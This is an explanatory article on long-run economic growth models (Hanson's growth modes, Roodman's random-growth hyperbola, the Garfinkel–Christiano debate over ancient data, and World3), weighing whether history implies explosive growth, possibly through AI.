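If people reinvest a constant share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the constant rate sA. This is a new growth mode, with exponential growth at a much higher rate. Hanson contrasts it with an intelligence explosion. He argues that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but perhaps five in history have raised growth so much, so being able to imagine one is not enough reason to expect it.

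This is a better argument for a new mode than the historical ratios, because it starts from something people can observe now. But it would be equally strong if farming had never sped up growth. The doubling time of weeks or months is also less certain than it seems, because one factory can expand quickly by buying steel, power and land from a much larger economy, while a whole economy has to expand those supplies itself. Hanson's 2000 draft cites his formal model of machine intelligence, in which the economy's doubling time falls to about a year, or possibly much less.

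In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI abilities to keep exploding but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and make no forecast for 2080 or 2100. Their view is compatible with Hanson's dates of 2067 or later, but not with the claim that a new mode is overdue.

Hanson now expects a decline before any new growth mode. In the 2026 essay, he argues that falling fertility will shrink the population and slow innovation further, and that heavy regulation will probably keep AI from making up for it. Industry might then have to rise a second time. He points out that industry-like growth also appeared in ancient Greece and Song China and did not last.

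### Steps that lead to a singularity

Exponential modes seem to avoid the infinity of the hyperbolic models, but Roodman has observed that an endless series of ever-faster modes brings it back. Suppose every mode lasts eight doublings and each is 150 times as fast as the last. The industrial mode, at 6.3 years per doubling, lasts about 50 years. The next one lasts four months, the one after that 20 hours, and the one after that eight minutes. The total is

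50 years × (1 + 1/150 + 1/150² + …) = 50 years × 150/149

Infinitely many modes therefore fit into the four months or so after the industrial mode ends. In this example, each mode multiplies output by 2^8 and the growth rate by about 2^7.2, so the growth rate rises as output to the power 7.2/8. Output thus follows a hyperbola with a scale effect of 0.9, but in steps.

Hanson thinks growth would reach physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition, but neither his fitted model nor a hyperbolic one includes such limits.

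The two descriptions imply different patterns of growth between jumps. During the farming era, output doubled about 7.6 times. In Hanson's model, the growth rate should have stayed constant until industry became noticeable. On a smooth hyperbola, it should have risen about 18-fold with a scale effect of 0.55, and nearly 200-fold with a scale effect of 1. Good population estimates for the millennia before 1500 could settle much of the question, but the existing ones are rough, and researchers still dispute how sharp a break the industrial revolution was.

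Another difference is that a new mode should already be growing at its own fast rate inside the old economy. Hanson found a possible example in scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and at that time world output took about a century to double. But the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. With so many series to choose from, some were bound to match the new mode's growth rate.

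Evidence from before farming is less useful for testing Hanson's sequence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says his model predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against an extra growth mode, but a single smooth curve would also predict them.

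## Roodman's random-growth model of world output

Hanson explains the uneven pace of history by a series of growth modes. Roodman instead assumes that one growth law has held for at least 12,000 years and that the unevenness is due to chance. A plague or an early invention can delay or speed up everything that follows, so recorded history is one of many possible paths. The paper dates from June 2020, and Roodman posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

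### Adding chance to the hyperbola

With Y for gross world product, the equation is

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δ Y) dt + σ √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The equation gives the change in output over a very short time dt. The term s Y^(1+B) is the familiar hyperbolic one, and here represents the part of output that people reinvest. The term δY is depreciation, a constant percentage loss as buildings decay and people forget skills, so δ is normally negative. In the remaining term, dW is a new random shock at every instant, as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

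Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. Let X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls at a constant rate. With shocks, it also fluctuates randomly, following a process that the mathematician William Feller worked out in 1951 and that economists later used to model interest rates. Feller's solution gives the probability that X has reached zero by any given date, which is the probability that output has exploded by then.

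Ordinary curve fitting does not suit a hyperbolic process, because the effects of a shock last and grow. Von Foerster and his students fitted population to the calendar date, which treats the Black Death as a temporary departure from a fixed curve. If an economy with B = 1 is on course to reach infinite output in 100 years, a 10% windfall today brings that date forward by 9 years, and a 10% loss delays it by 11. After 80 years, the windfall would leave output 83% higher than it would have been, and the loss would leave it 36% lower.

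Kremer's regression lets shocks persist from one period to the next, but not within the period between two observations. Making the periods equal in length would not fix this.

To measure the error in least-squares estimates of B, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and sampled them at the same relative intervals as the real data. Least squares overestimated B by only 0.019 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for the new method. The new method therefore mainly improves precision, and this improvement depends on the random-growth equation being right.

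### Why steady growth has to be assumed

A single variable is a drastic simplification, and Roodman justifies it with a larger model that has no randomness. In his example, output depends on technology A, capital K, population P, skills H and natural resources R:

Y = A K^0.3 P^0.3 H^0.3 R^0.1

Resources are fixed. Every other input gains from the reinvestment of output and loses a constant percentage to depreciation.

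If all four changing inputs grew by 1% a year, output would grow by 1.9%, because their exponents add up to 1.9. Investment is a share of output, so it would also grow faster than the stocks it adds to, and their growth would speed up. Growth can therefore stay at a constant positive rate only if the constants take exact, unlikely values. Typically the inputs either explode together or shrink towards nothing. When they explode, each one approaches a one-variable hyperbola, so a single equation for output may be good enough.

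The example already assumes that research gets harder as technology advances, but stability would require it to get much harder still. Each doubling of technology would have to cut what a given research budget adds to technology by a factor of 512. In this set-up, the estimate of how much harder American research has become since 1930 implies a factor of about 8.

Small differences in starting values can decide the outcome. Roodman ran the model twice, with population starting at 1 and technology, capital and skills starting at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded around year 1800, while the second never escaped decline.

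Solow's growth model avoids this by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that nothing in the model affects. With enough such inputs, the economy settles into steady growth, but only because the modeller assumed that the inputs grow steadily. Solow wrote that the steady state "may be a dangerous place" for growth theory to end.

Davidson agrees that steady growth is surprisingly hard to explain, but assigns about 75% probability to the explanation that research keeps getting harder and a steadily growing population has supplied enough extra researchers to make up for it. This explanation, too, takes a steady rate as given, in this case the rate of population growth. Roodman finds it less than convincing for the United States, where population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept growing at about the same pace.

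Steady growth arises by itself in at least one model outside Roodman's family. In economist Pietro Peretto's 2020 paper, new firms keep entering and spread research spending more thinly, which cancels the tendency to accelerate. But as Davidson notes, the model also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity, which is hard to believe. So the theoretical result is a good reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy, though it doesn't prove that steady growth can't last.

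### The estimates

Roodman chooses the constants that make the observed steps from one date to the next as probable as possible. Because ancient figures are so uncertain, he gives them about a third of the weight of modern ones. The table shows four versions, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the chance that output never becomes infinite, given its level in 2019.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion |
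|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 10^−138 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, every decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 10^−43 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 10^−153 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 10^−69 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version, which has only 35 observations. Starting in 10,000 BCE leaves out the time before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. Using one figure per decade reduces the influence of booms and recessions. After a boom, output tends to fall back towards its trend, which in annual data can look like growth slowing as the economy gets larger.

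These choices are reasonable, but the second has a large effect. With annual figures, Roodman's preferred date of 2047 moves to 2073, which is outside its 95% confidence range of plus or minus 16 years.

The million-year versions make it unlikely that the economy ever takes off. In the one with annual data, reinvestment outweighs depreciation only once world output exceeds $77 million a year, but the economy starts at $50 million. The chance that it never takes off is 97.8%, and it takes off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only people in a lucky history would be around to study it. He also says that the equation is surely incomplete. Incompleteness seems a much more likely explanation than luck, because the equation has no Malthusian balance between population and food to keep a small economy stable.

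The preferred version starts with output at $1.6 billion, far above the threshold of $69 million, so take-off is nearly certain, but its timing varies widely. In a set of 20 simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories. This is a good fit for an equation with four constants, though Roodman chose the constants to match the same record.

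The projected date hardly changes if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. Roodman divided the figure for 10,000 BCE by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, which moved the date to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors moved it to 2043. These tests don't address the more serious worry that the ancient figures get the pattern of growth over time wrong. If growth was really flat for most of the farming era, shifting the whole series up or down would not reveal it.

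To compare his series with DeLong's, Roodman ended both in 2000. His model then predicted an explosion in 2022 using DeLong's figures and in 2031 using his own. With his own data up to 2019, it predicted 2047. Adding nineteen years of data made the predicted date sixteen years later, so the wait from the end of the data fell only from 31 years to 28.

The model does worse on the other series. For world population, B is 0.56, almost the same as for output and less than half Kremer's estimate of 1.22. The median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because the series includes the fall in birth rates.

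For world income per head, B is 1.70, and in the median simulated history income becomes infinite in 6822 BCE. For income per head in France, which stands in for the richest economies, the date is 6674 BCE. Both series are nearly flat for thousands of years and then rise suddenly, a pattern that no single hyperbola can match. Roodman points out that the equation suits these series poorly, since income per head is not reinvested to produce more income per head. But as population growth slows, future growth in output will have to come mostly from income per head, which the equation fails to describe.

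### Where the fit goes wrong

Modelling chance explicitly makes the equation testable. If the model is right, each new observation is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, regardless of where the previous one fell. Roodman tested this by refitting the model at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier surprises. Growth since 1960 has been low relative to the model's predictions, most clearly in the four observations from 1990 onwards.

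Independent percentiles would rarely produce a long run of high values followed by a run of low ones. In a formal test on the preferred fit, a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The percentiles pass a separate test of whether they are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but Roodman warns that this may only be because there are so few of them. With annual data after 1950, the model fails both tests.

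The next table shows the recent part of the problem by comparing actual growth in each period with the rate that the preferred constants imply, given output at the start of the period and average random shocks.

| Period | Implied growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
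| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.6% |

Actual growth peaked in the 1960s, while implied growth kept rising. Actual growth fell below implied growth only in the 1980s here because these constants come from the whole record, including the later slowdown.

The last implied rate is close to the 6.5% given for 2019 by the formula T = 1/(B g), which leaves out the shocks. The model can miss by so much because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone. It gives two economies of the same size the same prospects, even if one has been growing by 3% a year for decades and the other by 7%. If growth in 2019 was 3.5% and B was still 0.55, the formula puts the singularity 52 years later, in about 2071.

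None of the recent shortfalls is extreme by the model's standards, but that is partly because its shocks are too large. With the preferred constants, the standard deviation of a single year's shock in 2019 is about 10% of world output, whereas actual annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Roodman acknowledges that the form of the shock term, chosen for convenience, may misstate how random history has been. Here it overstates the randomness, which makes decades of steady, moderate growth look more compatible with the hyperbola than they are.

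### A chance of 10^−69

In Roodman's preferred fit, the probability that an explosion never happens is about 10^−69. He had hoped that adding chance to the model would make an explosion possible instead of inevitable.

The number is so small because, when B is above zero, output in the equation can only explode or decay towards nothing. It cannot level off or settle into steady growth. To escape the explosion, the economy would need random shocks bad enough to shrink it until depreciation outweighs reinvestment. This happens below $69 million a year, about a millionth of output in 2019. So 10^−69 is roughly the probability that random shocks return the world economy to the Stone Age before it explodes. It does not measure the probability of continued growth of a few per cent or less, which is the outcome most economists expect.

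Population stopped following a hyperbolic path decades ago, yet the method used for output gives a probability of only about 10^−82 that population never becomes infinite. Nobody should believe that figure, which is a reason to doubt the method's figure for output too.

Even within the model, the exponent in the chance of escape isn't reliable. It ranges from −43 to −153 across the four versions, and it depends on a depreciation rate whose standard error is nearly four times the estimate. Raising depreciation by one standard error, with everything else fixed, changes the chance from 10^−69 to about 10^−53. With no depreciation, the chance would be exactly zero.

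Doubt about the equation itself matters far more. Someone who sees a 10% chance that growth follows a different law and stays moderate must put the chance of no explosion at 10% or more, whatever Roodman's model implies. Roodman says his simulated ranges allow for luck and for errors in the constants, but not for uncertainty about the model's structure.

The paper also reports that the data firmly reject exponential growth. The exponential model in that test assumes a single average growth rate for the whole 12,000-year record, which hardly anyone would defend. The test does not cover the more serious rival, which is that growth was hyperbolic until richer families began having fewer children.

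### From explosion to collapse

Roodman does not believe in infinite output either, and looks for what the equation leaves out. The model assumes that people invest fixed shares of output however much their circumstances change. This assumption may cause little error near a steady state, but it is hard to defend in an economy that doubles every few months. The model also omits physical constraints, such as the limit that the energy reaching the Earth places on economic activity.

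In the five-input example, a fixed stock of natural resources, with an exponent of 0.1, slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion. To get the collapse described earlier, Roodman lets resources change. They renew by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up at a rate equal to 1% of output, in the model's units. While the economy is small, resources slowly accumulate and bring the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Once output surges, production depletes them faster than they renew. Output is a product of all the inputs, so it falls to zero when resources run out, however much technology and capital there is.

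The collapse, like the explosion, follows directly from the model's assumptions. In that formula, other inputs can make up for dwindling resources but not for their complete absence, so the simulation is poor evidence that the world economy will collapse.

Roodman's main conclusion is that realistic models of long-run development are unstable. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks output might instead plunge or follow some complicated path in between.

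This conclusion is more careful than predicting a date, but it depends on the same assumption. The instability comes from feedback in which output increases every input, including population. The four observations since 1990 are easier to explain if that feedback has weakened, and an economy with weaker feedback could be quite stable. The long record supports the narrower claim that growth rates have changed enormously before and that nothing in economic theory guarantees today's rate will continue.

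### Davidson on trusting the dates

Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year in which world output grows by 30% or more. The median estimate is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. He then looked for reasons to believe this forecast.

Some of the evidence favours the model. Davidson refitted it to shorter records, starting at dates from 10,000 BCE to 1800. It always predicted explosive growth eventually, but at a later date when the recent slowdown made up more of the data. If the record started in 1300 or earlier, the model gave better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100. Davidson also thinks the feedback loop between people and ideas probably played an important part in history.

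Davidson distrusts the dates mainly because the demographic transition broke this loop. A model that assumes the loop still works should predict too much growth afterwards, as this one does. He therefore treats the recent errors as a sign that the model is outside its proper range, not as evidence that it was wrong about earlier centuries. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the model also underestimated the industrial revolution. He counts that error as evidence for a rival view, in which growth jumped once around that time instead of rising smoothly for thousands of years.

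He also objects that the model's predictions start from a growth rate of about 7%, which the world has not reached. His alternative, the "growth multiplier" model, keeps the historical tendency of growth to speed up but starts from 3.5%, the average of the previous twenty years. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, to the 2080s. He gives this version more weight than Roodman's when judging by the historical data alone.

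Davidson would trust models of this kind again if AI could replace human workers and so restart the loop. But 2043 then means little as a forecast, because the model assumes the loop has been running all along and can't be used to estimate when such AI might arrive. B could also change from 0.55 afterwards, since that value reflects how quickly people had children and shared ideas over twelve thousand years.

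## The dispute over whether economic history shows steady acceleration

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman fitted different curves to much the same numbers, and for most of history those numbers are guesses. Few countries held a census before the nineteenth century, and nobody measured world output until the twentieth. In 2020 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the estimates are too poor to show growth speeding up steadily before the industrial revolution. Roodman, Paul Christiano and others replied at length.

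### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long-run population series derive from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, calls their method educated guesswork. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas, and they joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. They give Burma's population from 400 BCE onwards, although their only numerical source before the colonial censuses is a count of houses in 1783. They also chose a low world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the rising curve they expected, so the rising curve in their figures partly reflects that expectation.

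Later researchers mostly copied these figures. Kremer took most of his estimates since 10,000 BCE from the atlas, DeLong took his from Kremer, and Hanson took his from DeLong. Maddison also relied on the atlas for most of the period before 1500. DeLong noted that the published series agree closely, but warned that this doesn't show they are correct. According to VoxEU, even for the nineteenth century the usual databases have yearly figures for only a handful of mostly rich countries.

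Economists estimate ancient output by multiplying a population estimate by an assumed income per person. Maddison assumed that people lived close to subsistence until 1500. DeLong instead inferred incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and he assumed that the same relation held earlier. An error in population therefore affects his output figures through both the number of people and their income. His method also assumes the Malthusian link between income and population growth, so his series cannot independently test a model that contains that link. The current world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still draws on Maddison's 2010 database.

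Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, are unusual in stating how uncertain their population estimates are. They put the uncertainty at 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE, based partly on their own judgement. Their estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4.4 million people, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. Newberry slightly prefers their database, HYDE, though it too takes most of its early figures from the atlas and similar sources.

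Much smaller errors than these can remove the acceleration within the farming era. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. The two rates would be equal if 231 million people were alive in the year 1, instead of Kremer's 170 million. HYDE's figure for that year is 232 million, but its figures for the other two dates are also higher than Kremer's, so a slight acceleration remains. Raising HYDE's figure for the year 1 by 17% would remove it.

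Population growth in the first millennia of farming is just as uncertain. Kremer's estimate of world population in 5000 BCE is 5 million and HYDE's is 19 million, which imply growth of 0.004% and 0.03% a year over the previous five thousand years.

### Garfinkel's case

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examines what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The main rival hypothesis is that the way growth worked changed once, around the time of the industrial revolution. Both predict faster growth after 1800, so only earlier data can distinguish them. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for the period from 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

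He then asked what the figures would show if they were accurate. With P for population, he estimated the equation

(dP/dt) / P = a P^b

where b is the scale effect B. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one estimate after another, he found that b is not significantly above zero until the data reach about 1750. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was significantly positive for most of the record, but mainly because of a single observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. This is the period for which HYDE's growth rate is more than six times Kremer's.

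Adding the last few centuries makes b clearly positive, but Garfinkel shows that a single jump in growth would do the same. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the regression would still find b above zero, because growth was faster when population was larger. Kremer's result for the full record therefore confirms that the growth rate rose, which nobody disputes, but can't show whether it rose gradually.

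This is a strong criticism of Kremer's test. It is weaker as evidence for a single break, because an interval that includes zero and reaches 0.5 is compatible with both exponential growth and a fairly strong scale effect. Garfinkel concludes that researchers know little about growth before the industrial revolution.

### Counting charcoal and bones

Garfinkel also looked for evidence that does not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists can date charcoal and bones by their radioactive carbon. More people leave more remains, so the number of finds from each century roughly tracks population, once researchers allow for the loss of older remains. In most of the published graphs Garfinkel examined, population surges within a short period, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many, it then stays flat or declines. Average growth over the few thousand years around each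 surge was about as fast as the standard estimates for the years 1 to 1500, so there is little sign that growth accelerated between the two periods. Garfinkel judged this from the graphs and did not analyze the finds statistically.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly analyzed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year, which doubles a population about every 1,700 years. Farming societies in Europe grew at about the same rate. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, accepts the comparison.

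At that rate the forager population grew about 18-fold in 7,000 years. If the growth rate had depended on population size, with a B of 0.55, it should have risen almost fivefold. Zahid and colleagues found a constant long-run rate, with large swings lasting from a few centuries to a thousand years. Foragers in two American states do not represent the world well, but the result counts against both Kremer and Hanson. If farming made no difference to the growth rate, invention probably did not set it, and the farming era was not a faster growth mode.

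However, the population cannot always have grown by 0.04% a year. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, counting back from a billion people in 1800, this rate would mean only a few individuals were alive 50,000 years ago. Average growth before then must have been much slower, so growth did speed up at some point, apparently before farming.

Christiano does not trust radiocarbon dates as a measure of changing growth. When people change how they live, they also change how much datable material they leave behind, so part of a surge in dates may come from new habits. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this dispute. He also concedes that genetic estimates probably do not help. They measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall while the actual population rises, for instance when one group wipes out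 another.

### Any scale effect above zero

Roodman objected mainly to how Garfinkel's draft stated the hypothesis. The draft said that the growth rate was "roughly proportional" to output, which means a B of 1. But growth heads for a singularity whenever B is above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Showing that B was not 1 would therefore refute Kremer's version of the hypothesis but not Roodman's.

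Garfinkel accepted this correction. He had started with B = 1 and then changed only parts of the document. He kept B = 1 for the radiocarbon graphs because the difference between 0 and 1 is easier to see by eye than a smaller one. But his population regressions did test whether B was above zero, so the correction weakens his reading of the archaeology more than the rest of his case.

Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor most other writers on the subject say how they measure a good fit. Any curve fits any data if every miss counts as noise, so a test needs a model of the noise. Garfinkel agreed that he had never said what would count as confirmation. He proposed as a standard that the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the noise. The upper end of his own interval, from somewhat different data and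 with simpler assumptions about noise, is about 0.5. The existing data therefore come close to failing the standard, but they are too inaccurate for a narrow pass or failure to matter.

### Was the industrial revolution a break?

Garfinkel leans towards a break mostly for reasons outside the growth figures. As far as he can tell, most prominent economic historians favour one. The industrial revolution happened in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress at the time. This is odd if growth depends mainly on the number of inventors. Modern history also shows that factors other than population size can hold growth back. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history because of different institutions. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people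 ate, burned or fed to animals, which limited how much each person could produce.

Christiano replied that coal fits the timing badly, since growth had already picked up between 1500 and 1800. Garfinkel agreed and attributed much of that earlier growth to trade and to crops brought from the Americas. Christiano also argued that having many causes makes a sudden break less likely, because growth would have sped up gradually unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that historians generally think the causes did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has a satisfying explanation.

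They also disagreed about China. In the figures Christiano used, its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which he took as a sign that China was accelerating too and might have industrialized within a few centuries of Britain. Garfinkel pointed out that maize and potatoes let farmers use land unsuitable for rice or wheat. In one set of estimates he cited, Chinese income per head fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought China had a good chance of growing and innovating rapidly again within 500 years.

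In Roodman's model, an error of 500 years is within the normal range of chance. The view that growth accelerated smoothly is therefore compatible with almost any account of why Britain industrialized first. But a model that can be wrong by five centuries is of little use for predicting what will happen in any particular century.

The economic historian Anton Howes added that total output may be a poor record of innovation, because an advance raises it only in proportion to the size of its industry. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300, when most of the economy was farming, would barely have raised total output. Some of the later acceleration may therefore reflect which industries inventions improved as well as how many inventions there were.

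### Years or doublings

Whether the record appears to contain a break also depends on how it is plotted. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2015) plots 1 divided by world output, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line. Nielsen finds that one line fits Maddison's data from 1000 to 1955, with no take-off around 1800. The line implies a singularity in 1972, but growth departed from it 17 years earlier. However, the period after 1820 takes up about the bottom sixth of such a plot, where a change is hard to see, and Maddison's incomes for the first five centuries of that period are largely assumed.

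The next table divides history by years and by doublings of output. It uses DeLong's series without his extra factor for new goods.

| Period | Years | Doublings of output | Average years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 | 10,000 | 5.6 | 1,800 |
| 1 to 1500 | 1,500 | 1.7 | 900 |
| 1500 to 1800 | 300 | 1.6 | 190 |
| 1800 to 1960 | 160 | 3.7 | 43 |
| 1960 to 2000 | 40 | 2.2 | 18 |

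Christiano expects the wait for a significant acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. On this view, periods should be weighted by the number of doublings they contain. The period before 1500 covers 96% of the years in the table but only half of the doublings, so its lack of clear acceleration matters less than it seems to. Weighting periods by length, as Garfinkel did in one of his tests, makes more sense if an acceleration is equally likely in any year.

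Counting by doublings rather than years also makes the recent slowdown a much bigger problem for the hyperbola. The slowdown does not show in the table's last row, which includes the fast growth of the 1960s. That row's four decades make up 0.3% of the years in the table but 15% of the doublings. Roodman's data show another doubling between 2000 and 2019, so the period since 1960 accounts for about three of the sixteen doublings since 10,000 BCE. If B were 0.55, the growth rate should have tripled over those three doublings, but it fell.

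Nobody can consistently dismiss both the farming era for having few doublings and the slowdown for lasting only a few decades, since that means measuring one period in doublings and the other in years. Christiano partly accepts this, saying that decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely.

### A start in 1700

If there was a break, its date is also uncertain. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) puts it at about 1700, some sixty years before the usual textbook date. Naudé ignores the order of the years and looks for the size above which the output figures follow a power law, meaning that the share of figures above x falls as a fixed power of x. For each possible threshold, Naudé fits a power law to the larger figures and measures the greatest gap between the fitted and actual distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The gap is smallest at $871 billion,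 the output estimate for 1700.

But a smooth hyperbola would also give a power law. If output y follows a hyperbola, the time left before the singularity is proportional to y^(−B), so the share of years with output above x falls as x^(−B). In Naudé's fit, that share falls as x^(−0.6), close to what Roodman's B of 0.55 would produce without any break. The date is also less exact than it looks, since the earlier estimates Naudé lists are for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and 1600. Employment records from England and Wales, which Naudé cites, are better evidence for an early start. They show that the main shift from farming to manufacturing happened between 1600 and 1700.

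Naudé uses a model from evolutionary biology to explain why industry came so late. In this model, an event requires k unlikely steps. If each step would normally take much longer than the time available, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to t^k. Naudé assumes six steps: a large population, better knowledge, the demographic transition, suitable institutions, a culture that values useful science, and cheap energy. The demographic transition, however, came well after 1700.

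The data do not support six steps either. When Naudé fits t^k to world output between the years 1 and 1700, k is 0.6. Naudé keeps the assumption of six steps and recalculates output to match it, which lowers the figure for 1600 from $778 billion to $681 billion. The new figures cannot be evidence for the model, since the model produced them. Another problem is that the formula gives the probability of an event, and there is no clear reason why output should follow the same curve before the event happens. These problems don't affect the date of 1700, because the threshold calculation doesn't use the number of steps.

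### What each reading implies for the coming century

Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. If better data ruled that out, he would turn to a model of history as a series of growth modes, which could also bring a dramatic acceleration this century. He thinks this would somewhat weaken his case for explosive growth through AI but not defeat it, because economic theory also supports it. This seems right if growth has come in a series of modes, but Garfinkel mainly defends the alternative that growth accelerated only once, which gives no pattern from which to project another acceleration.

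If output followed a smooth hyperbola with a B of 0.55, today's 3% growth would rise to about 4.4% by the time output next doubled and would become explosive within the century.

If growth rises in steps, history is a much weaker guide to when the next rise will come. Garfinkel thinks the two past jumps make another more likely than not, but he doesn't say when. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% in any one century. Two jumps in sixteen doublings of the economy suggest about 40%, because at 3% annual growth the economy doubles about four times in a century. The estimates differ only because one measures history in years and the other in doublings, and with so few jumps neither is very reliable.

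If the industrial revolution was the only acceleration, past growth gives no reason to expect another. Growth might continue at a few per cent a year or, as one commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested, fade as the supply of transformative inventions runs out. AI could still speed growth up, but the argument for that would have to rest on what AI can do.

Better population estimates for the period from 5000 BCE to 1500 would be the most useful historical evidence. In HYDE's figures, population doubled almost five times in those years, so a B of 0.55 implies that its growth rate rose about sixfold. A change that large should be visible even in quite noisy data. A flat rate would count against the hyperbola, but it would not show whether growth rose in a series of steps or a single acceleration. To tell those apart, researchers need to know whether farming itself raised growth. Zahid and colleagues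 found that it did not, while a genetic study that Newberry cites found a fivefold increase. Applying the same analysis to radiocarbon records from many regions that adopted farming at different dates could help resolve the conflict.

Future growth will be easier to measure than past growth. A new step up in the growth rate would probably begin in a small part of the economy. In Christiano's example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to total growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy. A smooth hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise within the next doubling. If the world economy doubles again at 3% a year, the hyperbola will have failed to fit about four doublings in a row.

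## World3 and models in which growth meets limits

Of the models so far, only Roodman's simulation of an economy that uses up its resources includes physical limits. World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), has them in every part. Dennis Meadows and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants. They started from a simpler model, World2, by the engineer Jay Forrester. In most runs of World3, population and industry grow exponentially, overshoot what the planet can support, and then fall.

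### Stocks, loops and delays

The main stocks in World3 are people, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. A stock changes only through its inflows and outflows:

next level = present level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

In World3, population changes through births and deaths, capital changes through investment and depreciation, and the stock of resources can only shrink. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) counts about 150 equations in the model, of which 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest connect the sectors, using more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

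Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more capital produces more output to invest. Other loops slow it down. If population outgrows the food supply, more people die. As resources run low, mining them takes more capital. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests.

Some of these links are guesses. The team had very little data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that ten times the 1970 level would have almost no effect and a hundred times would have a large one. When critics doubted such numbers, the team replied that the feedback loops matter more, because different numbers usually change the date of a collapse but not whether one happens.

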